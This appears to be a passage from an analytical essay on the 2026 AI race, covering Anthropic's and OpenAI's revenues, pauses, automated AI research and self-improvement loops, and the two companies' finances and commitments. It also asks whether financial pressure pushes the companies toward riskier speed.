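Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 45% in the third, which included OpenAI's August pause. Thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to weaknesses in Anthropic's models and partly to the quality of Astra. Despite the pause, OpenAI evidently competed well that autumn.

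A delay to pretraining takes longer to affect customers. Anthropic's next base model would not have reached them until 2027 anyway, so nobody can yet say how far the six-week delay will set the company back. A longer delay earlier in the year seems to have set it back more. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

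### The bet on automated research

The leading companies' main hope for an early, lasting lead is AI that does AI research, which could start an intelligence explosion inside a single company. The leader's own unpublished work would drive that explosion, so it would meet Kokotajlo's condition for a growing lead.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents spent four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

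Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", with AI improving AI, and as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic has published two measures of its progress:

- In *When AI builds itself* (2026), it said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026.
- In September 2026 it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

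Both figures are Anthropic's own, and it used its models to make the ratings behind the second.

A loop of this kind sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. Suppose a new model adds 10 percentage points to the speed of research, and each later model adds 80% as much as the one before. The additions are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and they never total more than 50 points. If each model instead adds 120% as much as the last, the gains keep growing until something such as a shortage of chips limits them.

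The published evidence suggests that the loop is not yet sustaining itself. If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work it leads, and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic's research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude led 90% of the work, the research would go ten times as fast. The real speedup could be larger than 1.35, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people have to check Claude's work.

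Two other findings also suggest that a self-reinforcing loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, has not taken off. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in September 2026 that the best models' scores on its capabilities index had risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024. Such a loop should have made that rate climb. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

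This could change quickly, since Anthropic's figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A larger advantage would also bring more danger. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes the company's warning to investors that using AI to speed up its research may make its models' abilities advance faster than its safety work.

Amodei has introduced a short delay at Anthropic. After training a model stronger than any before it, the company will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop its successors. He wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Techtrenches.dev objects that the 14-day rule exempts safety research, and that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety. The proposed law would slow the race more, because a company that obeyed it would not fall behind its American rivals.

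### Who can keep paying?

A company that misses an early win has to survive a long contest. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, compared OpenAI and Anthropic in late November, using unaudited figures.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue at the current rate | $81 billion | About $70 billion |
| Value of the company | About $1.2 trillion, on the stock market | $1.25 trillion, privately |
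| Commitments to buy computing power | $895 billion | $750 billion |

More is known about Anthropic, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Half-year accounts are normally unaudited. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from an accounting rule. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes that its investors could exchange for shares, and it had to record the increase as a loss. Its operating loss, which excludes that increase, was $693 million, and it made an operating profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter.

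Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, out of $141 billion it had raised since it began. In November it sold shares to the public. According to FORSMILE, that sale was worth about $93.5 billion, and a private sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, was worth about $26 billion. Anthropic may have received less from the public offering, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allowed existing shareholders to sell shares in it and keep the money.

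Anthropic's commitments are much harder to measure than the cash. Thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion over the coming decade. That tally includes chips, data centres and agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver.

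Spread evenly, the smaller sum comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, $16.8 billion according to Bloomberg, is equivalent to about $67 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, cloud contracts alone would take between two-thirds and almost all of it. But if Anthropic kept all the money from the November sales, it would have about $250 billion in reserve, enough to pay for three years of computing at the higher estimate with no revenue.

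Anthropic can survive a bad year, but probably not a long period in which customer spending doesn't grow. The company has warned that it may need more financing "sooner than expected" (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026), and investors may not always be generous. In one week before the IPO, some cut their estimate of the company's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, and it has put off its own share sale until 2027. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $115 billion more than it took in by the end of 2029. That forecast is old, and OpenAI's revenue and commitments have both grown very quickly since. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least another $30 billion from investors. OpenAI depends on new capital at least as much as Anthropic does, and outsiders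 know much less about how long it could operate without raising more.

Google and Meta, by contrast, have large, profitable advertising businesses, so either could cut its spending on AI and remain very rich. But AI has become expensive even for them. Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, the largest such sale in its history. Alphabet, Google's parent, made about $132 billion in profit in 2025, and SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 that Alphabet planned to invest $195–205 billion that year.

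Google also profits when its rival Anthropic succeeds. It owns part of Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models to its own cloud customers, and has contracts to supply the company with about $111 billion of computing. Because Google will benefit if Anthropic wins the race, it has less reason than the other companies to gamble on winning.

### Do weaker finances make a company hurry?

An actor choosing between sprinting and patience has more reason to sprint if its prospects in a long contest are poor. One might therefore expect OpenAI and Anthropic to take more risks than Google and Meta. Fixed payments add to the pressure to sprint, because a company has to keep its revenue growing to meet them, and customers pay for better models.

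The events of 2026 don't clearly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend most on outside capital, also have the best-documented pauses, perhaps only because they had more public incidents to respond to. Any pattern among just four companies that differ in many other ways would be weak evidence.

Anthropic's case suggests that a company's beliefs about technology may matter more than its money in how fast it moves. Anthropic has enough cash to be patient for several years, but according to thezvi, it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI starts improving itself. If it believes this, it has a reason to hurry despite its reserves.

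Selling shares to the public could still change how Anthropic behaves. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* argues that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, investors might criticize Anthropic as slow and too safe. Anthropic's founders have some protection from this pressure because they control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. The first reaction to the delay was mild. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it made headlines, although index funds had to buy the shares that day, which may explain much of the rise.

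The economist Jason Furman told Sweet that these companies' valuations and spending are what one would expect in a "winner-take-most" market, such as search, which Google dominates. He thinks it is far from certain that AI will be one, because customers can switch so easily.

Prices in November 2026 fit his view. Anthropic cut the price of its top model by 20%, and OpenAI then cut Astra's to the same level. A company that dominated its market would not have to cut its prices. But Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, so some of them may be building their work around its models, which would make switching harder. Automated research could also give one company a model so much better that price no longer mattered.

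If Furman is right, coming second is less disastrous than the companies fear, so they have less reason to take risks to avoid it. But OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy computing power on a scale that may make sense only for a dominant company. If several companies share the market and prices fall, they could all have good models and still struggle to pay for them.
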